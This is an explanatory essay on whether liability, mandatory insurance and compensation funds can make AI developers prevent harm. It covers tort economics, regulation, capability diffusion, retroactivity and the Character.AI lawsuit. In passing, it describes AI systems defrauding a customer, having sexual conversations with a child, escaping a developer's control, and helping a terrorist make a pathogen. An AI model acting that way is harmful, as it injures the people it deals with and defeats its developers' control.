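# Liability, insurance and compensation funds as safety measures for AI

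## How can a rule about paying for harm prevent the harm?

Liability, mandatory insurance and compensation funds are legal arrangements that determine who pays when an activity injures people or damages their property. Liability is a duty to pay for harm, which a court enforces afterwards. Mandatory insurance requires people to hold a stated amount of liability cover before they can carry out an activity, as many countries require of drivers. A compensation fund pays victims without an ordinary lawsuit, using money that a government or an industry raises by levy or tax.

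A company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to prevent it. Some lawyers and economists now want to apply that pressure to the companies that build and sell artificial intelligence. The argument is much older than AI, and most of it comes from work on cars, explosives and factory smoke.

### What a claimant has to prove

Most claims for accidental injury fall under tort law. A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. The law professor Gabriel Weil gave car accidents, punches in the face, keyed cars and medical malpractice as examples in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The usual remedy is compensatory damages, a sum that in theory leaves the victim indifferent between having both the injury and the money and having neither.

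Negligence is the main form of accident liability, and it requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. LibreTexts' *Negligence*, a chapter in an open textbook, lists four things the claimant must prove: duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty to act reasonably, fallen short of it, and thereby caused a loss that the law recognises.

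Causation is often the hard part. In the textbook's example, a car hits a pedestrian, and on the way to hospital her ambulance collides with a second car, whose owner had neglected its faulty brakes for years. The second collision kills her, and the question is whether the first driver is also liable for her death. Some scholars would split causation in two for cases like this, according to the UBC Wiki, a Canadian university's reference site. Factual causation depends on whether the harm would have happened anyway, and legal causation on whether the link is close enough to hold the defendant liable.

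A defendant can be careless and still owe nothing if the carelessness did not cause the harm. *Liability for Accidents*, a 2005 survey by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, gives the example of a surgeon who botches an operation on a patient who would have died even if the surgeon had done it properly. Where the cause is uncertain, courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the loss exceeds 50%. Under that rule, a factory that is always 40% likely to be the source of a neighbour's cancer never pays, so it has no financial reason to clean up. Courts have sometimes made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the loss instead.

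Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, even if they were careful. The claimant still has to prove causation and damage, but not a lack of reasonable care. American courts apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, meaning uncommon ones that create large risks even when done carefully. Weil's *Noema* essay *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two standard examples. Someone blasting with dynamite has to pay if rubble hits a passer-by, and the owner of a pet tiger has to pay if it injures a neighbour's hand.

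Product liability rules make manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. They borrow from both of the other regimes. If a bottle bursts because of a flaw in that particular piece of glass, the manufacturer is usually liable, however good the factory's quality control was. Claims about a product's design or missing warnings tend to depend on whether a reasonable alternative existed, so they are argued much like negligence claims.

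### The precaution model

Economists analyze incentives with a short formula. Let x be what a firm spends on precaution, p(x) the probability of harm at that level of spending, and h the size of the harm in money. The cost to society is x + p(x)h, the spending plus the average loss that remains. The best level of precaution minimizes that sum.

Suppose h is $100 million and the firm can spend nothing, $2 million, or $6 million. The last three columns give the firm's own expected cost under different legal rules. For negligence, assume that courts treat $2 million as reasonable care.

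| Precaution | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost | Firm's cost: no liability | Firm's cost: strict liability | Firm's cost: negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| $2m | 5% | $5m | $7m | $2m | $7m | $2m |
| $6m | 4% | $4m | $10m | $6m | $10m | $6m |

The first $2 million is worth spending because it removes $5 million of expected harm, but the next $4 million removes only $1 million more. The best choice is therefore to spend $2 million, even though this leaves a one-in-twenty chance of a $100 million loss. The goal in this model is to minimize total cost, which seldom means reducing risk as far as possible.

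A firm that owes nothing for harm spends nothing on preventing it. Under strict liability, the firm's costs equal society's in every row of the table, so it spends $2 million, its cheapest option. Under negligence, it also spends $2 million, because that is the least it can spend and still escape liability. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, works through a similar table and credits the first formal proof of the result to the economist John Brown in 1973.

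Judges had come close to this idea earlier. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the loss times its size. Few courts make this calculation, and Shavell claims only that they behave roughly as if they did, weighing risk against the trouble of avoiding it, usually with fairness in mind.

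Even when both rules lead to the same precaution, the firm bears the remaining $5 million of expected harm under strict liability, whereas the victims bear it under negligence. The court must measure the harm under either rule, but under negligence it must also find out what the firm did and work out what the firm should have done, which means knowing something like the whole table.

Under a negligence rule, courts can only enforce precautions they can see. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which affects safety but which no court could reconstruct. An otherwise careful driver has no legal reason to check it under negligence, but does under strict liability. The same problem likely arises in AI. A court can fairly easily establish whether a developer, the organisation that trains a model, ran a particular test before release, but it is harder to establish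 how hard the developer's staff looked for dangers that the test did not cover.

The model assumes that the firm is calculating and neutral towards risk, so that it treats a 10% chance of losing $100,000 the same as a certain loss of $10,000. It assumes that courts value harm correctly, victims sue, and the defendant can pay. It also assumes that the victim is a stranger to the firm. Customers who understand a product's dangers will pay less for it, which already gives the firm some reason to make it safer. But someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using an AI system may never have bought anything from its developer. Economists call such a loss an externality, a cost that falls outside the transaction and so is not reflected in the price.

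### How carefully, and how much

The discussion so far concerns care, meaning the precautions a firm takes while doing something. A firm also chooses how much of the thing to do, or whether to do it at all. Economists call this the activity level, and negligence and strict liability differ most in how they affect it.

Suppose the figures in the table describe each launch of a new product, and one more launch would be worth $4 million to the firm before it pays for precautions. Under negligence, the firm spends $2 million on reasonable care, owes nothing for any accident, and goes ahead with a gain of $2 million. Society loses $3 million on the launch, since the victims' expected harm is $5 million. Under strict liability, the firm would bear the full $7 million for care and expected harm, so it drops the plan. In a longer example from Shavell, where each repetition of an activity is worth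 less than the one before, people engage in it four times if there is no liability, three times under negligence, and two times under strict liability, which is the best number for society.

Courts could in principle ask whether an activity was worth doing, but they rarely have the information to judge. Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people on the road. Weil expects courts to treat AI cases the same way, examining the safeguards around a model but not the decision to train or release it. This is a large part of his case for strict liability, because the decision to release a system may matter more than any safeguard when nobody yet knows how to make the system safe.

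Under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves, at least where the loss is to property. The law usually addresses this with a defence of contributory negligence, which denies payment to careless victims. The defence doesn't limit the victim's own activity level, such as how many miles a cyclist rides among cars. Shavell showed that no rule based only on the two parties' care leads both to choose the right levels of care and activity, so the choice of rule depends on whose activity it is more important to restrain. The excess activity that a negligence rule allows hardly matters when the activity is nearly harmless if done carefully, but it matters a lot for blasting, where much of the risk remains after every reasonable precaution.

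### Liability compared with safety regulation

An alternative to liability is to tell firms in advance what to do. A regulator requires the $2 million precaution and punishes firms that skip it, whether or not anyone gets hurt. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) reduces the choice between the two to four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

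Liability usually requires the state to know less than regulation does. A regulator needs to know the costs and probabilities of every option to prescribe the right precaution, whereas a court applying strict liability needs to know only the $100 million in harm. The firm, which knows its own business best, works out which precautions to take. In the AXRP interview, Weil called this the key advantage of liability for AI. Neither governments nor companies know which steps would make an advanced system safe, and liability puts the burden of finding out on the companies, which have most of the expertise.

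But liability deters a firm less if the firm might escape suit. Victims may not know they have been harmed, as with an odourless carcinogen, or may be unable to trace the source. If the firm in the table expects to be sued after only some accidents, its expected liability falls in proportion. Below a 40% chance of suit, the $2 million precaution costs the firm more than it saves, so the firm spends nothing. A firm with less than about $40 million to lose would also spend nothing, even if it were certain to be sued. Regulation does not depend on what a firm can pay, at least when the regulator can inspect and stop the activity before it causes harm.

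It is harder to say whether liability or regulation costs less to administer. Courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors must visit safe firms as well as dangerous ones. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter in a 1994 volume from the US National Academy of Engineering, concludes that tort may be the cheaper way to control very unlikely events. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, later made a fuller argument from the same difference in timing. But lawsuits are expensive once they start. Several estimates in Shavell's survey put the administrative cost at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

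Shavell thought that his four factors fitted actual practice fairly well, since societies leave the typical tort to the courts and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that combining liability with regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack information and liable firms may not have to pay for all the harm they cause. Both problems seem acute for advanced AI. Its developers know far more than any regulator, and the worst harms under discussion could exceed anything a developer could pay.

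### What insurance does to the incentive

Few firms want to carry a 5% chance of owing $100 million. Liability insurance replaces that risk with a regular payment, the premium, and the insurer pays the damages. This seems to defeat the purpose of liability, since the firm no longer pays for the harm it causes. For this reason, the Soviet Union prohibited liability insurance, and some American states still bar cover for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish or deter.

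Whether insurance weakens the incentive to take precautions depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer sets its premium by estimating the probability and size of the claims it will have to pay, then adding an amount for its expenses and profit. If we ignore that added amount and assume the insurer can see which precautions the firm takes, full cover costs $10 million if the firm spends nothing on precautions, $5 million if it spends $2 million, and $4 million if it spends $6 million. Including precautions, the firm's total costs are $10, $7 and $10 million, the same as without insurance, so it still spends the $2 million.

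If the insurer cannot see the precautions and charges every firm the same, a fully insured firm gains nothing from spending $2 million on them. It therefore doesn't take them, and the chance of harm stays at 10%. This weakening of the incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard. Insurers respond by leaving part of the loss with the customer. The precaution cuts the probability of harm by five percentage points, so it pays for itself only if the firm would bear more than $40 million of the loss. A deductible, the part of a claim that the customer pays first, could leave the firm with that much of the loss, as could a policy limit, the most that the insurer will pay, of less than $60 million.

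An exclusion goes further than a limit and removes a whole kind of loss, such as war damage, from the policy. Limits and exclusions protect the insurer and restore the firm's reason to be careful. They also leave victims dependent on the firm's own assets for any loss the policy doesn't cover.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also lists more active methods that insurers use, such as monitoring customers, making cover conditional on particular safety practices, and refusing claims from customers who broke the policy's terms. Some insurers pay for safety research or lobby for stricter regulation. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, accepts that none of this guarantees a safer industry. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates, and he treats this as a question to settle separately for each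 industry.

The same condition applies to compulsory insurance. Shavell argues that if insurers can observe precautions and set premiums accordingly, requiring full cover gives even a firm with few assets the right incentive, because the firm pays in advance for the risk it creates. If insurers cannot do this, compulsion can make firms less careful than they would have been uninsured, and forbidding insurance would sometimes work better.

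Compensation funds raise a similar pricing problem. A levy based on each firm's risk would work much like an insurance premium. For example, a firm would owe $10 million if it took no precautions and $5 million if it spent $2 million on them. Someone would have to estimate that risk before any harm occurred, whereas a court can measure the damage afterward. A flat levy avoids this estimate and can pay victims just as much. But if it replaced liability altogether, the firm would owe the same whether or not it spent the $2 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend it.

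## Why might these measures still work after a dangerous capability has spread?

Experts disagree about which dangers AI will bring and how soon. Some supporters of liability think this makes it especially useful, because courts measure harm only once it has happened. Their argument about timing has four premises:

1. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will arrive.
2. Limits on who can use a capability protect people only while few actors have it.
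3. Capabilities spread to many actors soon after they first appear.
4. Liability depends on what someone did and what harm followed, so it needs no forecast and still applies after a capability has spread.

If all four claims are true, a liability law already in force will help whenever the capability arrives and keep helping after it spreads. The uncertainty about arrival dates is hard to dispute, but the claims about access limits and liability need some qualification.

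### How long access limits last

A government worried about a particular capability, such as breaking into computer networks, can try to control who gets it. It might require a licence to train the most powerful models, or make developers offer a new model only to vetted customers at first. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that such controls become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they impede beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

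Diffusion, the spread of a capability from a few developers to many actors, now seems to take months. Much of it happens through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that recent open-weight models are about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on a broader measure of ability in early 2026.

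Once someone publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and restricting the original developer doesn't stop the people who have them. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was accelerating cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking capabilities out of malicious hands, and he agrees.

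Still, limiting access for a few months can have lasting benefits, but only if people use the delay to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argued on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* that society needs this time to build resilience. If a hospital fixes a software flaw during the buffer, the fix still protects it after the capability has spread.

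### Why liability needs no forecast

Tort law covers new technology by default. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the duty to take reasonable care already applies to AI developers. A developer that carelessly releases a harmful model may therefore have to pay damages even without AI-specific legislation. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues more broadly that general rules about fraud, injury and contract can govern inventions that nobody foresaw when judges developed those rules.

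Politicians can also make companies liable for the harm their AI does without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Strict safety rules impose costs at once, so passing them requires a consensus that the risk justifies the expense. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that under liability, the cost scales automatically with the risk. A developer that doubts the danger can act on its own judgment, but must pay for the harm if it is wrong. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) add that courts make the key decisions after the harm, when they have more facts.

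Legislators must still pass a new law if they want liability to go beyond the existing rules. In 2024, California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have assigned liability to AI companies. The law he signed a year later, S.B. 53, requires large companies to report risks and safeguards, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that it does not focus on liability. Dickinson would not want a new liability law, because he thinks that large technology companies tend to shape the statutes meant to restrain them and that rules written for one technology become outdated. His argument supports ordinary tort law but not the new strict liability statute that Weil favours.

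The spread of a capability can also make lawsuits harder to win, because victims have more possible sources to trace. If a fraudster could have done the same thing with any of twenty models, the developer of the one they used might argue that the loss would have happened anyway. It isn't clear how courts would treat that argument.

The timing argument applies less well to mandatory insurance and compensation funds than to liability, because officials have to set the amount of cover or the levy in advance. Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold point out that if companies did not expect to pay for the harm they cause, their premiums would no longer reflect that harm.

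### One capability and three possible dates

Suppose that in January 2027 a country adopts two laws because it fears AI systems that can break into company networks without expert help. One law bars developers from releasing a model that passes an official test for this ability. The other makes companies that offer AI models pay for break-ins that people carry out using those models. Nobody knows when the first model with this ability will appear.

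Suppose that break-ins cost victims $10 million a month once the public can use the ability, and that open-weight models acquire it six months after the first developer does. Until then, all the misuse happens on the first developer's service. Afterwards, only half of it happens on the services of companies that a court can reach. Those companies can cheaply halve the misuse of their own services by monitoring customers, and will do so if they have to pay for the harm. The table shows the harm each law prevents in the two years after the ability first appears.

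| Ability first appears | Release restriction | Liability statute | Both laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | $0 | $45m | $45m |
| July 2027 | $60m | $75m | $105m |
| July 2030 | $60m, or $0 if the test misses it | $75m | $105m, or $75m if the test misses it |

If the ability appears in July 2026, anyone can already download it by the time the restriction begins, so the restriction prevents nothing. If it appears in July 2027, the restriction prevents six months of misuse, a benefit worth $60 million. The benefit is the same if the ability appears in 2030, provided that the officials who designed the test years earlier correctly guessed what the ability would look like. But developers will have spent three and a half years testing for an ability that did not yet exist.

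The liability statute prevents $5 million of harm a month while only one developer has the ability, and $2.5 million a month after that. It is less effective than the restriction during the first six months, but it keeps working afterwards and does not depend on the test. If break-ins turned out to cost $100 million a month, the companies' bills would rise tenfold without any change in the law, and they would have reason to pay for much more expensive precautions.

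These results depend heavily on how much of the misuse passes through companies that courts can reach. If the share after diffusion were a tenth instead of a half, the statute would prevent only $39 million of harm in the later two cases, less than a working restriction would. The case for the restriction would also be stronger if the capability could do irreparable damage in its first month. In every row, the two laws together prevent at least as much harm as either alone, as one would expect from Shavell's work on combining liability with regulation.

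### Can a new law reach past conduct?

In the example, the companies know about the liability statute when they decide what to do. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, says that "the expectation of liability, not the actual damage awards" shapes a company's decisions. A law passed in 2028 cannot influence a 2026 decision to publish a model's weights, which may be the decision that matters most because nobody can take the weights back.

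Such a law might not even make the developer pay, because American courts presume that a new statute does not apply to past conduct. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). A colleague sexually harassed Barbara Landgraf at work when the law gave her no right to damages. Congress created that right in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, while her appeal was pending, but the Court refused to apply the Act to her case.

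Under *Landgraf*, a judge first checks whether Congress expressly stated which events the statute covers. If not, the judge asks whether applying the statute to earlier events would take away rights that people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or impose new duties on completed transactions. If so, the statute governs only later events. The Supreme Court reasoned that people should be able to know the law before they act. It also worried that legislators under political pressure might use retroactive laws to take revenge on unpopular groups, and an AI company could easily be unpopular after a disaster.

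Congress can override the presumption by making its intention clear. The Supreme Court called the constitutional obstacles to retroactive civil laws modest, though it warned that retroactive punitive damages "would raise a serious constitutional question". The political obstacles may be greater. In 1990 Congress passed a version of the civil rights bill that covered past cases, but the president vetoed it, citing its "unfair retroactivity rules" as one reason.

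Whether a new liability law covers an AI model that has already been released may depend largely on which event the law names. Suppose a developer releases a model in 2026, Congress passes a liability law in 2027, and a criminal uses the model to cause harm in 2028. If the law says only that it takes effect in 2027, the developer can argue that it doesn't apply because the release was already complete. If the law expressly covers all harm after 2027, whatever the release date, that argument is much weaker. The developer would then also have a reason to do what it still can to prevent harm, such as helping software companies fix the flaws that its model can exploit.

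Judges' rulings, in contrast, usually apply to past conduct. In *Rivers v. Roadway Express, Inc.* (1994), which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Landgraf*, two garage mechanics said that their employer had fired them in 1986 because of their race. The Court had interpreted the relevant civil rights law narrowly in 1989, and Congress broadened it in 1991. The 1989 ruling applied to the mechanics even though it came after they lost their jobs, but the 1991 statute did not. The Court reasoned that a court interpreting a statute explains what it has meant since it became law, whereas Congress changes the law.

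Courts have traditionally thought of judge-made rules, such as those of negligence, in a similar way. When they overruled a decision, they treated it as having always been wrong. Modern courts have come to accept that they can limit a new ruling to the future (Hoesly, 2015), but this remains the exception. So if a state's highest court decided in 2030 that publishing a certain kind of model was abnormally dangerous, a developer could owe damages for releasing one in 2026.

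A cautious developer would take this possibility into account now, but it can't easily estimate the odds. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. For this reason, Weil wants legislatures to establish strict liability in advance, and he says he isn't arguing for leaving the rules to judges.

### What slow courts do to the incentive

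Even with a clear rule, a claim can take years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment, while an AI model that is among the best in the world today may be obsolete within a year. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. A jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and the company appealed until 2008, when the Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million.

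Delay makes liability cheaper for a firm. If the firm discounts future costs at 10% a year, $100 million payable in ten years is worth about $39 million today. In the earlier model, the firm spent $2 million on precautions only if it stood to lose more than $40 million, so a ten-year delay would be just long enough to make it skip them. Courts often add interest to damages, which offsets some of this effect. Delay also means that the managers who chose to take the risk may have left by the time the firm pays.

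Courts will also be slow to tell companies what the law requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that most viable tort claims settle before judgment, so judges get few chances to develop new rules. A judgment in 2034 about a model from 2026 could still establish a lasting principle, such as a duty to test for foreseeable misuse before release, but it would be less useful as a guide to which tests to run.

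A company that has caused a very large loss might take more risks while it waits for the verdict. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a developer that expects the judgment to bankrupt it. Another accident would cost it little more, so it might gamble on a risky new system that could earn enough to save the business.

Even slow lawsuits give companies some incentive to be careful. Years of legal fees, document requests and bad publicity harm a company whatever the verdict, and van der Merwe and colleagues accept that the threat of a long lawsuit can strongly influence companies. Mandatory insurance could also make companies pay sooner, because the premium is due when they deploy the model.

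### Laws passed after a disaster

Legislators who fail to act early might still pass a liability law once a disaster has shown the danger. The US Congress argued about oil spill liability for some fifteen years without passing a comprehensive law. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, both houses unanimously approved the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

The Act makes the owners and operators of ships strictly liable for cleanup costs and a range of other losses, up to a limit. For large tankers, it raised the general federal limit from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton, so the owner of a 100,000-ton tanker would normally owe at most $120 million, up from $15 million. The limit does not apply if the spill results from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules. Owners must also prove in advance that they can pay up to the limit, usually through insurance or a guarantee.

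A compensation fund covers losses that the shipowner does not pay for. Congress had created the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in 1986 but had not authorised spending from it. The 1990 Act put the fund into operation, financed by a five-cent tax on each barrel of oil and limited to $1 billion per spill. The Act also required new tankers to have double hulls, so it combined all three financial measures with direct regulation.

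But the Act was in some ways an easy case for late legislation. It applied only to spills after it became law, so Exxon's liability for the 1989 spill depended on older rules. It could still do a lot of good, because tankers would keep carrying oil along American coasts for decades. The Act took almost seventeen months to pass, even though it built on years of earlier drafts. At the rate AISI and Epoch AI measured, an AI capability could go from a leading developer to open-weight models more than twice in that time. A late law is more useful when the dangerous activity continues much as before than when the harm comes from a single release that nobody can undo.

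Congress responded very differently to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Eleven days later, President George W. Bush signed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act, which gave the airlines $5 billion in aid and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, and capped their liability for the attacks at the amount of their insurance. In November, Congress set similar limits on the liability of aircraft manufacturers, airports and the owners of the World Trade Center, among others.

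The September law also created a victims' fund, which paid the injured and the families of the dead without requiring proof that anyone had been careless. In return, recipients gave up the right to sue the airlines. The fund paid out about $7 billion, all of it from taxpayers, and about 97% of the families of those killed joined it. It compensated victims faster and more generously than the Exxon litigation did, but it gave the airlines no financial reason to improve security.

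In the 1990 Act, Congress expanded liability only for future accidents, but its 2001 law reduced liability for a disaster that had already happened. A company that expects the same protection as the airlines has less reason to fear liability for a national catastrophe than for an ordinary accident.

It is hard to know whether Congress would respond to an AI disaster by expanding liability, as it did after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, or by limiting it, as it did for the airlines after the September 11 attacks. Exxon was a rich company whose own ship had caused the damage. The airlines were victims as well as potential defendants, and politicians feared that they would collapse. If a developer lost control of its own system, Congress might treat it like Exxon. If terrorists misused a model on which much of the economy depended, legislators might well protect its developer. Supporters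 of liability therefore have a reason to want a law in place beforehand, although Congress could still suspend it afterwards.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler?

In a 2024 exchange in the online magazine *Lawfare* about how much to rely on liability, Van der Merwe and colleagues gave tort law an important but secondary role. They liked that courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and that companies would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But if they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation, and they saw tort law mainly as a way to fill the gap until regulation is in place. They worried that courts are slow, that some harms would be too large for a company to pay for, and that others, such as election interference, rarely give anyone grounds to sue.

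They also thought liability might favor overconfident companies. The companies that push ahead fastest could be the ones that most underestimate the danger of their models, and a company that wrongly believes its model is safe will not fear a lawsuit. Regulation would make every company take certain precautions, whatever it thinks of the risk.

In his reply, Weil argued that liability deals directly with the main problem, the externality. He said strict liability pushes companies to look for new safety methods, whereas regulators are better at enforcing established ones. He also pointed out that to set the right level of regulation, regulators have to estimate the risk before they have seen a system fail.

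Weil proposed to address overconfidence with mandatory insurance, with the required cover increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities. The insurer would judge the risk more cautiously, and a developer that could not find affordable cover or enough capital of its own could not deploy the model. This seems a good answer, but it gives up part of the timing argument, because someone would have to decide which capabilities are dangerous and measure them before deployment, much as a licensing agency would. Weil acknowledges that the proposal is partly advance regulation.

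*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives race dynamics as one of the main examples of where liability fails. Suppose Meta publishes a model, and Chinese developers learn enough from it to get closer to the leading companies. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead, takes less care, and releases a system that hurts someone. Meta contributed to that harm, but no court would hold it liable, because the chain of causes is too long. This matters for the timing argument because the spread of a capability puts pressure on the leaders to move faster.

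When a developer discovers a better safety method, its competitors can copy it, so the developer bears the cost of the research while others share the benefit. Weil suggests prizes and public subsidies for such research. He accepts that developers could move to countries with weaker rules, and that damages have little influence on government officials, who would be in charge if a state nationalised its AI companies. His method for dealing with catastrophes too large to compensate depends on smaller accidents happening first.

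Ramakrishnan, who took part in the exchange, has since become more sceptical of liability. In September 2024, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that it might be too early for detailed regulation, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, and that the United States should build on tort law instead. In his 2026 article, he writes that such capabilities "are now emerging" and that relying mainly on liability to deal with them will become increasingly untenable. He still defends negligence as the best basis for AI lawsuits, but he wants independent experts or officials to have the power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

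Ramakrishnan is concerned partly that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating the dangers of their models, because doing so creates evidence that victims could later use in court. He considers this especially serious in AI because society depends on the developers themselves to discover the risks. He thinks it was reasonable to rely on liability while dangerous capabilities were still hypothetical, but that liability becomes less adequate as they arrive. This is nearly the opposite of the timing argument, according to which liability is most valuable once other controls have failed.

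## What must AI companies pay for today, and what would proposed laws change?

An AI company in the United States may have to pay if its carelessness injures someone or damages their property. Ramakrishnan calls this kind of liability, known as ordinary negligence, the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Product liability may also apply, but tort law varies by state, and no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. The European Union's new rules treat software as a product and start to apply on December 9, 2026.

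### What counts as carelessness

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, is the fullest general guide to the American rules. It concludes that developers face considerable liability, particularly if they release models without rigorous safety procedures. Liability depends heavily on what other companies do. If most developers test whether their models could help someone build a weapon, a court will usually treat a failure to run such tests as strong evidence of negligence. A careful company that publishes its methods can therefore raise the legal standard for its competitors. The primer also suggests monitoring how customers use a model, protecting its weights from theft, and installing safeguards that are hard to remove.

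However, a company can be held liable even if it takes the same precautions as its competitors. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Negligence law mostly protects people's bodies and property. It imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan imagines a careless developer whose AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer, and another whose model has sexual conversations with a child and causes severe distress. Under existing negligence doctrine, neither victim could recover damages from anyone. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using an AI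 model would probably face the same obstacle. This greatly weakens developers' incentive to prevent such harms, so Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release models that do things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them.

Victims also have to prove what the developer did wrong, and the company holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan expects victims in the worst cases to find enough of it to reach a jury. But the search costs money, which lowers the settlement a victim can get and may deter some from suing. He proposes that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, juries should be allowed to infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. Courts have long allowed a similar inference about physical accidents. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street, and the judges did not require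 him to show how it had come loose.

Proposals like these may reach judges through the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law often influence courts. Ramakrishnan is one of the lawyers drafting its project on AI, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

### Is a model a product?

Product liability appeals to victims because, as Lawfare points out, a claimant can focus more on defects in an AI product and less on its developer's opaque internal practices. But the law developed around physical objects such as cars and water heaters, and courts generally refuse to treat ideas and information as products.

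In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which wild ones to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product, so product liability did not apply. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. A chatbot conveys information as the book did, but people can also use it as a technical tool.

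The first important ruling on the question came in a case about a suicide. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, and he became deeply attached to one based on *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

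In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. Conway ruled in May 2025 that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about what the characters said to her son, and also that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects.

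She relied partly on an earlier Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone, allegedly because the Lyft app had distracted him. The victim's complaint was about how the app worked, and the crash had nothing to do with any ideas expressed in the app.

Her distinction applies less clearly to the dangers that worry AI safety researchers most. If a model explained to a terrorist how to make a pathogen, the developer could argue that the harm came from information, as it did with the mushroom book. The victims could reply that the defect was a missing safeguard, which is a design choice. Conway's reasoning seems to favour the victims, but she was ruling on a preliminary motion, and other judges do not have to follow a federal trial court.

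Her ruling on free speech was even more tentative. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights but said she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. If a higher court ruled that such output is speech, many claims over model output could fail.

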